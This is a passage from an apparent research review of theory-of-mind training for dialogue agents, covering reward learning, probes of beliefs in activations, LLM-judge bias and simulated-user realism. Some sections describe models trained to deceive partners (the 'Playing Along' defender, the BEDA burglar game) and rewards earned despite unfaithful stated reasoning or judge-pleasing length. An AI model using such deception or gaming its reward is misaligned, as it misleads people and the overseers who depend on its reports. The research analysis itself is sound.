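| Training | All questions | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 36% |
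| Imitating correct answers | 83.1% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 76% |

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning with reasoning carried over to other datasets. On ToMATO, which is based on conversations, the model's score rose from 67.5 to 70.4 per cent, while training by imitation lowered it to 56.8. On ExploreToM it rose from 62.0 to 71.0 per cent, but that dataset has shortcuts. Better evidence comes from stories rewritten with a small change, such as "likes" to "dislikes", that reverses the answer. On these, the score of the model trained with reasoning fell by 8 points, and that of the model trained by imitation fell by 17.

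Reinforcement learning can therefore teach some transferable theory of mind when the training data offer no easier way to score well. SOTOPIA-RL lacks both conditions that helped in these experiments, clean data and written reasoning. Its policy generates dialogue without reasoning first, and in the experiments, training without reasoning did not improve results on questions about attitudes, the ones closest to what William feels. Simulated partners may also allow shortcuts. If the partner model accepts nearly any polite compromise, a policy can score well without identifying the partner's goal.

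A model can earn a reward even when its written reasoning is wrong. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to write a rule before answering. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague secretly swaps it for almond milk. The rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte. A correct answer earned 2 points and a rule in the right format earned 0.5, and failing either test lost the same number of points. The reward did not depend on whether the rule was true.

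Models trained this way averaged 74.2 per cent on four datasets, compared with 67.0 per cent for free-form reasoning. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the rules that the trained models had written, rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer made its answers worse. The small models' own answers had improved, so their stated beliefs may not explain those answers.

### Finding beliefs in a network's activations

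A more direct way to look for beliefs is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations. For a belief that is either true or false, a linear probe calculates

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the belief is true. If the probe works on new examples, the activations carry the information in a form that is easy to extract.

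*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes such an experiment with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, apparently the one in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). The models processed false-belief stories, and probes on their attention heads, the components that pass information between words, could separately decode what the main character believed and what was true. In Maxi's story, the activations would distinguish the blue cupboard from the green one. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' scores on theory-of-mind questions, which suggests that the models use this information. Later work on more models found that larger size and instruction tuning made the representations more reliable.

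*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to models that process images as well as text and also finds that linear probes can separate different characters' beliefs.

These results make it plausible that a dialogue policy represents something about its partner, but they don't show that reward training produces that representation. If ordinary language-model training already produces such representations, a successful probe on SOTOPIA-RL's policy might only detect what Qwen2.5-7B had learned before reward training. Another limitation is that the stories state who saw what, while William may never state his goal.

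### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would change only the partner's hidden goal. Researchers could write many pairs of scenarios in which Mia's instructions and William's visible profile are identical, but one William wants to avoid closeness and the other wants to be sure of staying warm. They could then run the same test on the original model, the cloned model and the reward-trained policy:

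1. **Compare the policy's choices.** Until William speaks or acts, Mia's input is the same in both versions, so any systematic difference in her behaviour would reveal a leak in the set-up. After that, a policy that responds to his goal should offer turns more often to the William who dislikes closeness.
2. **Probe the activations.** A probe would try to predict William's goal after each of his turns. The researchers should test it on new scenarios and wordings, and compare it with a classifier that sees only his words. Otherwise it might detect the word "close" rather than his goal.
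3. **Change the activations.** The researchers would leave the conversation as it is and replace $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction the probe associates with disliking closeness and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. They would also try random directions of the same size.

Suppose the reward-trained policy offers turns to 70 per cent of the Williams who dislike closeness and 30 per cent of those who want warmth. If pushing the activations raises the rate for those who want warmth to 60 per cent, while random pushes leave it near 30, the policy is probably using the information the probe found. If the push has no effect, the policy may ignore that information or store what it uses in another form.

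Comparing the three models would show what the rewards contributed. If the probe works equally well on all three but the push changes only the reward-trained policy's offers, then the rewards trained the policy to use information already present in the original model. If the probe works better after reward training than after cloning, then the rewards also improved the representation itself.

Success would still show only that the policy tracks goals. To test whether it also tracks beliefs, the researchers could have William think there is a second blanket in the car when Mia knows there isn't. A policy with theory of mind should predict that he will suggest fetching it, and should tell him it isn't there before asking him to share.

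## Training models to infer the partner's mental state before speaking

A developer can have the policy write down a model of the partner's mind instead of relying on rewards to produce one. ToMA, the method from Hwang and colleagues, trains a language model to write a short paragraph about both speakers' mental states before each utterance. The model then uses this paragraph as input when it generates the utterance.

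### How ToMA selects mental states

Hwang and colleagues began with 500 episodes from the *SOTOPIA-π* training data. They took two conversations for each scenario and cut them off after at most four turns, before either speaker was likely to have achieved its goal. From each partial conversation, they produced training examples in five steps:

1. The model in training wrote two alternative paragraphs about the speakers' mental states. Each mixed the speaker's own states with first-order beliefs about its partner.
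2. For each paragraph, the model wrote two possible next utterances, which made four pairs of state and utterance.
3. The conversation continued from each pair for up to four turns, with Qwen2.5-14B as the partner model.
4. Gemini Flash, a model from Google, gave each speaker a goal score.
5. The researchers averaged the two speakers' scores and kept every pair with an average of at least 9. If no pair reached 9, they kept the best one.

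Let $H$ be the scenario, the speaker's goal and the partial conversation, and let $m^*$ and $u^*$ be a mental state and an utterance that the researchers kept. Fine-tuning minimises the average of

$$L=-\log P_\phi(m^*\mid H)-\log P_\phi(u^*\mid H,m^*),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. The first term trains the model to write the mental state, and the second trains it to write the utterance that follows from it.

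This is supervised training on examples selected by reward, like the self-reinforcement in *SOTOPIA-π*. Unlike *SOTOPIA-π*, ToMA compares several continuations of the same conversation, so one pair can't score higher than another because of the scenario or the opening turns.

In Hwang and colleagues' illustration, the model plays William, the friend who wants to keep the blanket. Suppose it writes the following four pairs (the scores are invented).

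| What William writes about Mia | What William says | William's score | Mia's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is cold and believes that he is cold too | Suggests taking turns | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| She is cold and believes that he is cold too | Offers her a spare jumper | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| She is cold but believes that he is exaggerating | Explains how badly he feels the cold | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| She is cold but believes that he is exaggerating | Refuses and goes to sleep | 10 | 0 | 5 |

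Only the first pair reaches 9, so the model learns to write that Mia believes he is cold too and then to suggest taking turns. Each speaker's score is capped at 10, so an average of 9 requires at least 8 for each. The selection rule therefore favours compromises even when the model plays the character with the blanket.

### Results on SOTOPIA-hard

The table gives the average goal score when two copies of the same model talk to each other and GPT-5-mini judges them. These scores aren't comparable with SOTOPIA-RL's 7.81, which came from a different judge and partner.

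| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Prompted to write mental states | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on utterances only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMA) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Much of the benefit comes from the prompt, without any training. The prompt alone accounted for 0.60 of the 1.06 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained. It also raised the score of GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, from 6.24 to 6.67.

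For Qwen2.5-7B, training on utterances as well as mental states raised the score by only 0.02, much less than the variation of about 0.13 between repeated runs. When Hwang and colleagues averaged the scores of four judges, training on mental states alone scored slightly higher, at 6.05 to 6.00. Llama did benefit from the combination, which scored 0.86 points higher than training on mental states alone on the same average.

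Writing mental states had a larger effect on relationships. Qwen2.5-7B's relationship score rose from 0.58 to 2.17 with the prompt and to 2.33 with ToMA, but only to 1.36 with training on utterances alone. Llama's score started at −1.59, meaning its conversations usually harmed the relationship, and rose to 1.27 with ToMA.

ToMA also made better use of longer conversations. As the researchers raised the maximum length from 5 to 20 turns, the untrained model's goal score fell, probably because the model kept repeating the same argument. With the prompt, the untrained model's score rose slightly and then fell after 15 turns, while ToMA's kept rising. In its successful conversations, ToMA relied more on compromise and concrete proposals than the untrained model did, and less on building rapport and repeating requests.

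However, small changes to the procedure can have sizeable effects. The 3B model's average over goal, relationship and knowledge was 4.01 with two utterances per mental state, 3.81 with three and 4.18 with four. There is no obvious reason for the average to fall and then rise, so a lead of 0.2 points in these experiments may be due to chance.

### Talking to a different partner

Two ToMA models may do well together because both look for compromises. Hwang and colleagues therefore also paired ToMA with untrained partners of several sizes. The table gives only the speaker's own goal score on SOTOPIA-hard.

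| Size of the partner | 3B, prompted | 3B, ToMA | 7B, prompted | 7B, ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.85 | 4.01 | 3.84 | 4.39 |
| 7 billion | 4.35 | 3.95 | 4.35 | 4.34 |
| 14 billion | 3.58 | 3.64 | 4.12 | 4.27 |
| 32 billion | 3.63 | 3.48 | 3.77 | 4.14 |

Training helped the 3B model with two partners and hurt it with the other two. The 7B model improved with three partners and stayed level with the fourth.

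With ToMA, the average of the two speakers' goal scores rose in nearly every pairing, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that it helps both speakers. But the average can rise even when one speaker does worse. When the 7B model talked to the largest partner, the average rose from 5.83 to 5.86. The model's own score rose by 0.37, so its partner's must have fallen by 0.31. When the 3B model talked to the same partner, the partner's score rose by 0.39 and the model's fell by 0.15.

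Even after training, the 7B model scored 4.14 in conversations where the largest partner scored about 7.6. A model trained to pursue both goals may concede too much to a partner that wasn't.

### Useful mental states and accurate ones

ToMA's training never checks whether a statement about the partner's mental state is true. Suppose Mia actually believes William is exaggerating. His offer to take turns still works, so the training data pair it with the false statement that she believes he is cold too. The correct statement led to worse utterances, so it doesn't appear in the data.

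Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this. They define a useful mental state as one that helps the speaker reason about its partner and achieve its goal, and they don't try to recover the partner's true state. They leave better ways of evaluating the states to future work. A partial check would be easy, because SOTOPIA stores each partner's goal and a judge could compare it with the mental state the model wrote.

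One of their sample conversations shows why this check matters. Sophia wants a fair price for the rights to her play, and her friend Miles, who owns a production company, has a limited budget. Before Miles has said anything, the model playing Sophia writes that Miles values her input and is eager to discuss a production. It has no evidence for this, and the prompt tells it to avoid guessing. The two then agree on a series of community showings. The conversation is friendlier than the untrained model's haggling over $40,000 to $50,000, but in nine turns nobody mentions a price for the rights.

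First-order statements, which are about the partner's mental state, made up 82.4 per cent of the mental states written by the 7B ToMA model and 77.7 per cent of those written by the prompted model. The researchers suggest that ToMA is better at inferring what others think, but the figures show only that a larger share of its statements are about its partner.

If the states needn't be accurate, they may help because they include the speaker's own intentions, which makes them partly plans. In the same conversation, Sophia writes that she intends to propose a smaller production, and then she proposes one. The benefit may therefore come from planning, as with AMPO, and not from the guesses about Miles. A model trained only on the utterances from the same selected conversations scored lower, so the benefit doesn't come merely from copying the compromises in them. But that model writes nothing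 before it speaks, so the comparison can't show whether the planning or the guesses helped.

Generating extra text before speaking might help regardless of its content. Hwang and colleagues' appendix contains no test with irrelevant text, mental states from another conversation, or general reasoning of the same length. They report that ToMA adds only 47 tokens on average to the untrained model's 204, but this count probably leaves out the mental states. In one test, the 3B model's count was 167 both with and without a prompt that asks for five or six extra sentences.

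*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that standard ways of improving reasoning don't reliably improve strategic behaviour in social settings, which suggests that extra reasoning isn't enough by itself. But that conclusion covers many models and tasks, so it doesn't show what happened in ToMA.

The prompts used to write the training examples probably left out the partner's goal. The description of the method lists both speakers' private goals as part of the context, but the prompts in the appendix, which are more specific evidence, contain only the speaker's own. If the partner's goal had been included, the model might have learned to state its partner's goals confidently without any evidence from the conversation.

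### Testing whether the beliefs need to be right

*BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) included the kind of control that ToMA lacks. It keeps the speaking model fixed and trains a separate belief estimator, which uses BERT, a small language model. For each fact $E$ in a supplied list, the estimator predicts the probability that $E$ is true and the probability that the partner knows it.

These predictions limit which facts the speaking model may use. To coordinate with a partner, it uses facts that the partner probably knows. To mislead one, it uses facts that are probably true but that the partner probably doesn't know:

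$$P(E)\ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{partner does not know }E)\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, both probabilities must be at least 0.9. In one game, a homeowner tries to make a burglar open the wrong container. A Rolex is in a resin container, and the estimator predicts that the burglar doesn't know about a noise coming from it. The homeowner mentions the noise as a reason to distrust that container, and the burglar chooses the other one.

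The table shows how often the homeowner succeeded with four of the seven speaking models that Li and colleagues tested. "Random beliefs" means that arbitrary beliefs replace the estimator's predictions.

| Method | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 52.7% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 80.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no beliefs | 58.7% | 35.7% | 63.1% | 63.9% |
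| Random beliefs | 59.3% | 41.3% | 52.3% | 80.9% |
| BEDA | 73.3% | 46.1% | 64.8% | 92.7% |

Across all seven models, random beliefs raised the success rate by an average of 1.9 percentage points and BEDA raised it by 11.4, so most of the benefit came from having the right beliefs. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate by 4.1 points on average, but it worked nearly as well as BEDA for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Hwang and colleagues trained. So some of ToMA's gain with that model could come from reasoning of any kind.

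Wrong beliefs lowered success more in a cooperative game, in which two speakers try to find a mutual friend. Random beliefs lowered the success rate by about 13 points on average over five models, while BEDA raised it by 9.3. The estimator was right about 90 per cent of the time in both games. It was right only 74 per cent of the time in a third task, where campers divide supplies, but BEDA still reached better deals than the other methods.

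These games suit BEDA because a short list covers everything the partner might know. Nobody could supply such a list for William, whose reluctance to share might come from the cold, embarrassment or an old argument. BEDA also mostly estimates what a partner knows, but in a dispute between friends, what the partner wants or feels may matter more.

A small study with people is consistent with BEDA's results. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) compared a robot with and without a component that infers its human partner's goal. The pairs needed an average of 5.2 steps with the component and 6.4 without it. The study also measured how much probability the robot gave to the person's true goal, the check that ToMA omits.

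### Comparing inferences with human labels

In most real conversations, no simulator stores the listener's actual mental state. For *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead collected 504 persuasive dialogues and had human annotators check and correct labels that language models had suggested for each turn. The labels cover the listener's desire (unwilling, hesitant or willing), the listener's beliefs about the proposal, and the persuader's strategy.

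Their system uses no reward training. It looks up similar moments in 404 of the labelled dialogues and infers the desire first, then the beliefs, then one of nine strategies. For the desire $d$, it combines two sets of probabilities:

$$d^*=\arg\max_d\big[\alpha P_{\text{model}}(d)+(1-\alpha)P_{\text{examples}}(d)\big].$$

$P_{\text{model}}$ comes from the language model, and $P_{\text{examples}}$ is the share of the retrieved examples with that label. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. For beliefs, the system puts the retrieved examples into the model's prompt. To choose a strategy, it uses a similar formula that gives the examples more weight.

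In one dialogue, Mary tells John to study online privacy before a job interview. John thanks her but says he isn't sure how relevant it is. GPT-5 classified him as hesitant, but the annotators had labelled him unwilling. Four of the five retrieved examples were also labelled "unwilling", so $P_{\text{examples}}$ for that label was 0.8. If the model had given "unwilling" a probability of 0.3, the combined value would have been 0.55, high enough for that label to be chosen.

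The table gives accuracy on 100 dialogues that the system could not look up.

| Model | Desire | Beliefs | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning | 50.9% | 39.4% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with Ma and colleagues' method | 72.8% | 54.6% | 39.8% |

The retrieved examples clearly help Qwen match the labels, whereas general reasoning hardly helps. But a model can match the labels without correctly identifying what John wants. The annotators' rules count "I am not sure" as negative and a first reply with only negative remarks as unwilling, though many readers would call John hesitant. The examples show Qwen how the annotators apply these rules, while GPT-5 has to infer this without examples.

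Ma and colleagues also tried the system with six volunteers, who each chose five topics and played the listener. Five graduate students then judged the system's replies more persuasive than GPT-5's in 42.8 per cent of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3 per cent. The lead narrowed to 42.5 against 36.3 per cent when GPT-5 reasoned step by step. These judgements don't show whether the volunteers changed their minds. The system also chose from a list of persuasive strategies, so its advantage may not come from better inferences about the listener.

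### Rewarding accuracy and success separately

When a simulator stores what the partner knows, a developer can reward a model directly for inferring it correctly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Playing Along*, using a game where an attacker asks where a person works and a defender tries to make the attacker believe a false answer. For example, Diana works in the Operations division, in the Support department, on the Escalation team. An attacker who already knows her division will notice the lie if the defender says she works in Research. The defender therefore has to find out what the attacker knows and tell a lie consistent with it.

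Before each reply, the defender writes down what it thinks the attacker believes. After the conversation, it can earn two rewards:

- **Success.** It earns 1 if the attacker ends the conversation confident in a false answer and has learned nothing new that is true.
- **Accuracy.** It earns 1 if its written notes correctly identify what the attacker knew at the start.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with a version of GRPO on 225 scenarios. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker. In the hard scenarios, the attacker already has part of the answer.

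| Defender | Success, hard scenarios | Success, all scenarios | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Trained for success | 34.4% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Trained for accuracy | 40.6% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Trained for both | 42.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, untrained | 34.4% | 57.8% | 48.9% |

Rewarding only success made the defender's written beliefs more accurate. This is evidence that outcome rewards can improve theory of mind when the best reply depends on what the partner knows. SOTOPIA-RL's policy doesn't write down beliefs that training could improve, and many of its conversations may not require such precise knowledge of the partner.

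A more accurate picture of the partner's mental state also improves success directly. When Xiao and colleagues told the untrained defender exactly what the attacker knew and changed nothing else, its success rate in the hard scenarios rose from 16.7 to 59.4 per cent. The same change raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate over all scenarios from 58.7 to 99.3 per cent.

The case for combining the rewards is weaker. Over all scenarios, training for both beat training for success alone by 4.7 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.3. In hard scenarios with three types of attacker that the defenders hadn't met in training, the combined reward was never the single best. Against an attacker that bluffed about what it knew, the defender trained for both succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent for the one trained for success alone.

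Training a model for accuracy can also make it worse at achieving its goal. When Xiao and colleagues trained a defender on the accuracy reward for 50 per cent longer than usual, it did little except ask questions. Its accuracy was 50.7 per cent, well above the untrained model's, but it fooled the attacker in only 26.0 per cent of conversations, less often than the untrained model did.

SOTOPIA could support a similar pair of rewards. The policy playing Mia would write down a guess at what William wants, and after the conversation a judge would compare the guess with his stored goal. The reward would still have to include the goal score, or Mia might keep questioning William about the blanket without proposing a solution.

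*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses the simulated user's true mental states in training but doesn't reward the model for guessing them. An oracle model sees the user's changing mental state and writes the assistant's replies, and a student model learns to imitate those replies without seeing the state. Unlike ToMA's examples, these replies are based on the user's actual state. But the student can learn to respond to that state only if the conversation reveals it. For example, if the oracle offers to take turns because it knows that William dislikes closeness, but William hasn't yet said so, the student can learn only how often such an offer is right.

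## How well simulated scores predict success with people

A goal score in SOTOPIA predicts how a policy will do with people only if the judge rates conversations much as people would and the partner model behaves much as a person would. Researchers can check each condition separately, or they can have people talk to the policy. The papers on SOTOPIA-trained models mostly check the judge, because having people read transcripts is easier than having them take part in conversations.

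### Judges' scores and readers' scores

*SOTOPIA-π* gave an early warning in 2024 that GPT-4 can overrate a trained model. GPT-4 gave the trained Mistral-7B model a goal score of 5.71 and itself 5.89, but human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore scored the trained model 1.42 points higher than people did, and itself only 0.64 points higher. The gap between GPT-4 and the human raters grew as training raised GPT-4's scores.

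The human raters scored the trained model higher than untrained Mistral-7B by 2.05 points for believability, 1.91 for relationship and 1.11 for social rules, and by 0.91 on average over all seven dimensions. These figures imply that their goal score rose by about 1.35 points, a little over half of the 2.46-point rise in GPT-4's goal score.

Selecting conversations by a judge's score makes some inflation likely. Suppose the judge's score $J$ for a conversation is $H+E$, where $H$ is the score people would give and $E$ is the judge's error. A filter that keeps the highest values of $J$ favours good conversations, but it also favours ones that the judge overrates. If $H$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, then

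$$\mathbb{E}[H\mid J]-\mu_H=\frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(J-\mu_J),$$

where $\mu$ is an average and $\sigma^2$ a variance. The fraction equals the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With a correlation of 0.7, only about half of a selected conversation's apparent advantage is real, and a policy that imitates it also learns whatever made the judge overrate it.

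Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores for three of their models. They used 28 conversations per method, two for each hard scenario, with the cloned model playing the partner. Four annotators first practised on five sample conversations and agreed on how to score them. Two of them then scored each conversation without knowing which method had produced it.

| Method | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score | Difference | Correlation |
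|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| SOTOPIA-RL (all three rewards) | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

Switching from *SOTOPIA-π* to the goal reward raised both scores by nearly the same amount, 0.37 points with GPT-4o and 0.39 with people. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the GPT-4o score by another 0.60 points but the human score by only 0.09. Even so, the correlation between the two scores rose to its highest value.

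These results don't contradict each other, because correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose people give three conversations scores of 4, 5 and 6, and the judge gives them 6, 5 and 7. The correlation is 0.5, and the judge's average is 1 point too high. After more training, people again give 4, 5 and 6, but the judge gives 6, 7 and 8. The judge now ranks the conversations in the same order as people do, and the correlation is 1 because every score is exactly 2 points too high. A high correlation helps a developer pick out a single model's best conversations, but deciding whether a new model is better than an old one requires accurate averages.

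The human scores are too imprecise to show that the two extra rewards did not benefit people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.05 points, so a true gain of 0.60 would be compatible with a measured gain of 0.09. The rise in correlation is also uncertain. With 28 conversations, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.40 to 0.84 for *SOTOPIA-π* and 0.73 to 0.94 for SOTOPIA-RL.

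GPT-4o's three averages are also identical to its averages for the full SOTOPIA-hard test, so they probably cover many more conversations than the annotators read. Some of the difference between GPT-4o's scores and the annotators' could come from the choice of conversations. The annotators also rated the cloned model, but the comparison leaves it out, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning raised their ratings over cloning alone.

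Agreement with human scores looks better for SocialRL. Wang and colleagues compared the judge's scores for 100 conversations with the average scores of three annotators who worked independently. The correlation was 0.930 for goals and 0.946 for relationship change. For 497 individual turns, the correlation between human scores and those of the model that supplied the process rewards was 0.816.

If people and the judge had given only yes-or-no scores, and half the goals had been achieved, a correlation of 0.93 would mean they disagreed on three or four conversations in 100. The requirement to quote the partner's agreement probably helps, because it leaves less room for opinion than a scale from 0 to 10. But a single correlation for the whole audit can't show whether people would have given SocialRL the same lead over its rivals.

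For ToMA, Hwang and colleagues had human annotators read GPT-5-mini's explanations of its scores. The annotators considered 93.3 per cent of the explanations valid, with 90.7 per cent agreement among themselves. This suggests that obvious mistakes are rare, but a score can be too high even when its explanation is valid. For example, a judge might give Mia a 9 with the correct explanation that William agreed to take turns, where a person would give her a 7 because she nagged him into it.

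### Changing the judge and the partner

Yu and colleagues argue that SOTOPIA-RL doesn't merely exploit GPT-4o's preferences, because its gains persist with other judges and partners. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged the same methods, and all of them scored SOTOPIA-RL higher than cloning, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. GPT-4o, which supplied the training ratings, gave a difference of 1.05, in the middle of this range, so the improvement isn't peculiar to that judge.

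This evidence predicts less well what people would think. All five judges also scored SOTOPIA-RL 0.56 to 0.90 points higher than the model trained on the goal reward alone, while the difference in human ratings was 0.09. If the human figure is roughly right, the judges share a bias that people don't have, and adding a sixth judge wouldn't reveal it.

Length is one candidate. SOTOPIA-RL's utterances average 77 words, about twice as many as the cloned model's, while those of the model trained on the goal reward alone average 52. Its conversations averaged 19.6 turns, close to the limit of 20, compared with 14.4 for the cloned model. Yu and colleagues present the longer conversations as evidence of engagement, and sometimes that may be right. But language models may give more credit for thoroughness than people do, and someone in a cold tent may not want to listen to 77 words at a time. To test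 this, researchers could shorten SOTOPIA-RL's utterances without changing their content and have people and models score them again.

Yu and colleagues also changed the partner and kept GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard.

| Partner | Cloning | Goal reward only | SOTOPIA-RL | SOTOPIA-RL's gain over cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
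| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 | 0.76 |

SOTOPIA-RL beat the cloned model with all five partners. The gain ranged from 0.17 to 1.48 points and was largest with GPT-4o, whose conversations had supplied the training data. With Claude, however, SOTOPIA-RL's average over all seven dimensions was lower than the cloned model's, 3.24 compared with 3.35. The model trained on the goal reward alone did worse than the cloned model with two of the five partners. A person is another new partner, and probably differs more from these models than the models differ from one another.

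The SocialRL experiments give another reason for caution. When Wang and colleagues retrained SOTOPIA-RL and tested it on SOTOPIA-hard, it beat cloning by 1.75 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner and by 0.74 with Qwen3-8B, but trailed it by 0.06 with Qwen3.5-35B and by 0.77 with GPT-5.5. Although their version may be worse than the original, the results suggest that a policy can learn to do well with partners like those in its training without learning to handle stronger ones.

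Changing the judge made little difference to ToMA's measured gains. Averaged over four judges, ToMA raised the goal scores of its three base models by 1.06, 1.27 and 1.53 points on SOTOPIA-hard, slightly more than when GPT-5-mini alone did the scoring. Quirks in GPT-5-mini's scoring are therefore unlikely to explain the gain. But Hwang and colleagues still had both speakers use the same model, so this test doesn't resolve the separate doubts about how ToMA does with other partners.

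### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

The same tests show how much a goal score depends on the set-up. The table gives some of SOTOPIA-RL's results on SOTOPIA-hard, all with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy.

| Trained by | Partner | Judge | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Cloned model | GPT-4 | 8.25 |
| Yu and colleagues | Cloned model | GPT-4o | 7.81 |
| Yu and colleagues | Cloned model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.35 |
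| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 6.38 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.34 |

The highest and lowest scores are 3.91 points apart, several times the lead that most papers report for a new method. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the judge lowers the score by 0.46 for the same policy. When Wang and colleagues tested both methods with the same four partners and the same judge, SocialRL averaged 5.99 and SOTOPIA-RL averaged 5.09. Comparing that 5.99 with the 7.81 reported for SOTOPIA-RL in a different paper would make SOTOPIA-RL look much better.

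Simulated scores also depend on the maximum length of a conversation. ToMA's lead over the untrained model grew as conversations got longer, so its size partly depends on the limit Hwang and colleagues chose. The tests of Dialogue Action Tokens lasted only three rounds, which would hide an advantage that takes longer to develop.

Comparing gains over a common starting point helps only a little. SOTOPIA-RL's gain over cloning was 1.05 points in Yu and colleagues' main test but averaged 0.41 in Wang and colleagues' version. The most reliable comparisons come from a single study that runs every method with the same partners, judge and turn limit, and includes partners that none of the methods trained with.

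### How realistic simulated partners are

Human ratings of transcripts can't show whether the partner model behaved like a person. If the model playing William gives up the blanket after one polite request, a rater may correctly conclude that Mia achieved her goal, even though a real friend would have refused.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this kind of difference in customer service. They used τ-bench, a test in which a language model helps customers change flights or return purchases and a program checks whether the airline's or shop's records end up correct. Another language model normally plays the customer. The researchers gave that role to 451 people, who followed the same written instructions in the same 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated customers.

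For each feature of the conversation, such as how often customers were polite or repeated themselves, they calculated

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100,$$

where $M$ is the value for the model and $H$ is the value for people. If people express annoyance in 20 per cent of conversations and the model does so in 5 per cent, the score is 2 × 5 / 25 × 100 = 40. Averaging related features gave a score for each of four kinds of behaviour. The researchers also measured how far the agent's success rate with the simulated customers differed from its success rate with people, for groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

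The table includes GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B because many of the SOTOPIA experiments used them as partners. The first row compares separate groups of people with one another. The overall score also reflects how closely a simulated customer's ratings of the service match people's.

| Customer | Style | Sharing information | Asking for clarification | Reacting to errors | Difference in success rate | Overall |
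|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 9.6 points | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 12.5 points | 69.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score of the 31 models. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

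Simulated customers were also too positive when they rated the service. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale, and its overall rating was too high by 18 per cent of the scale. An objective test of the outcome would not have corrected this, because the program's check of the final records had little relation to what people thought of the service.

These results may not apply exactly to disputes between friends. A customer and an airline's agent usually both want to complete a booking, while William and Mia want different things. The effect could be worse in a dispute, because an overly cooperative partner model concedes the point in dispute. On the other hand, SOTOPIA explicitly instructs William to keep the blanket, which may make the partner model concede less than usual. The people in the study were also acting out written instructions and had no real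 trip to book.

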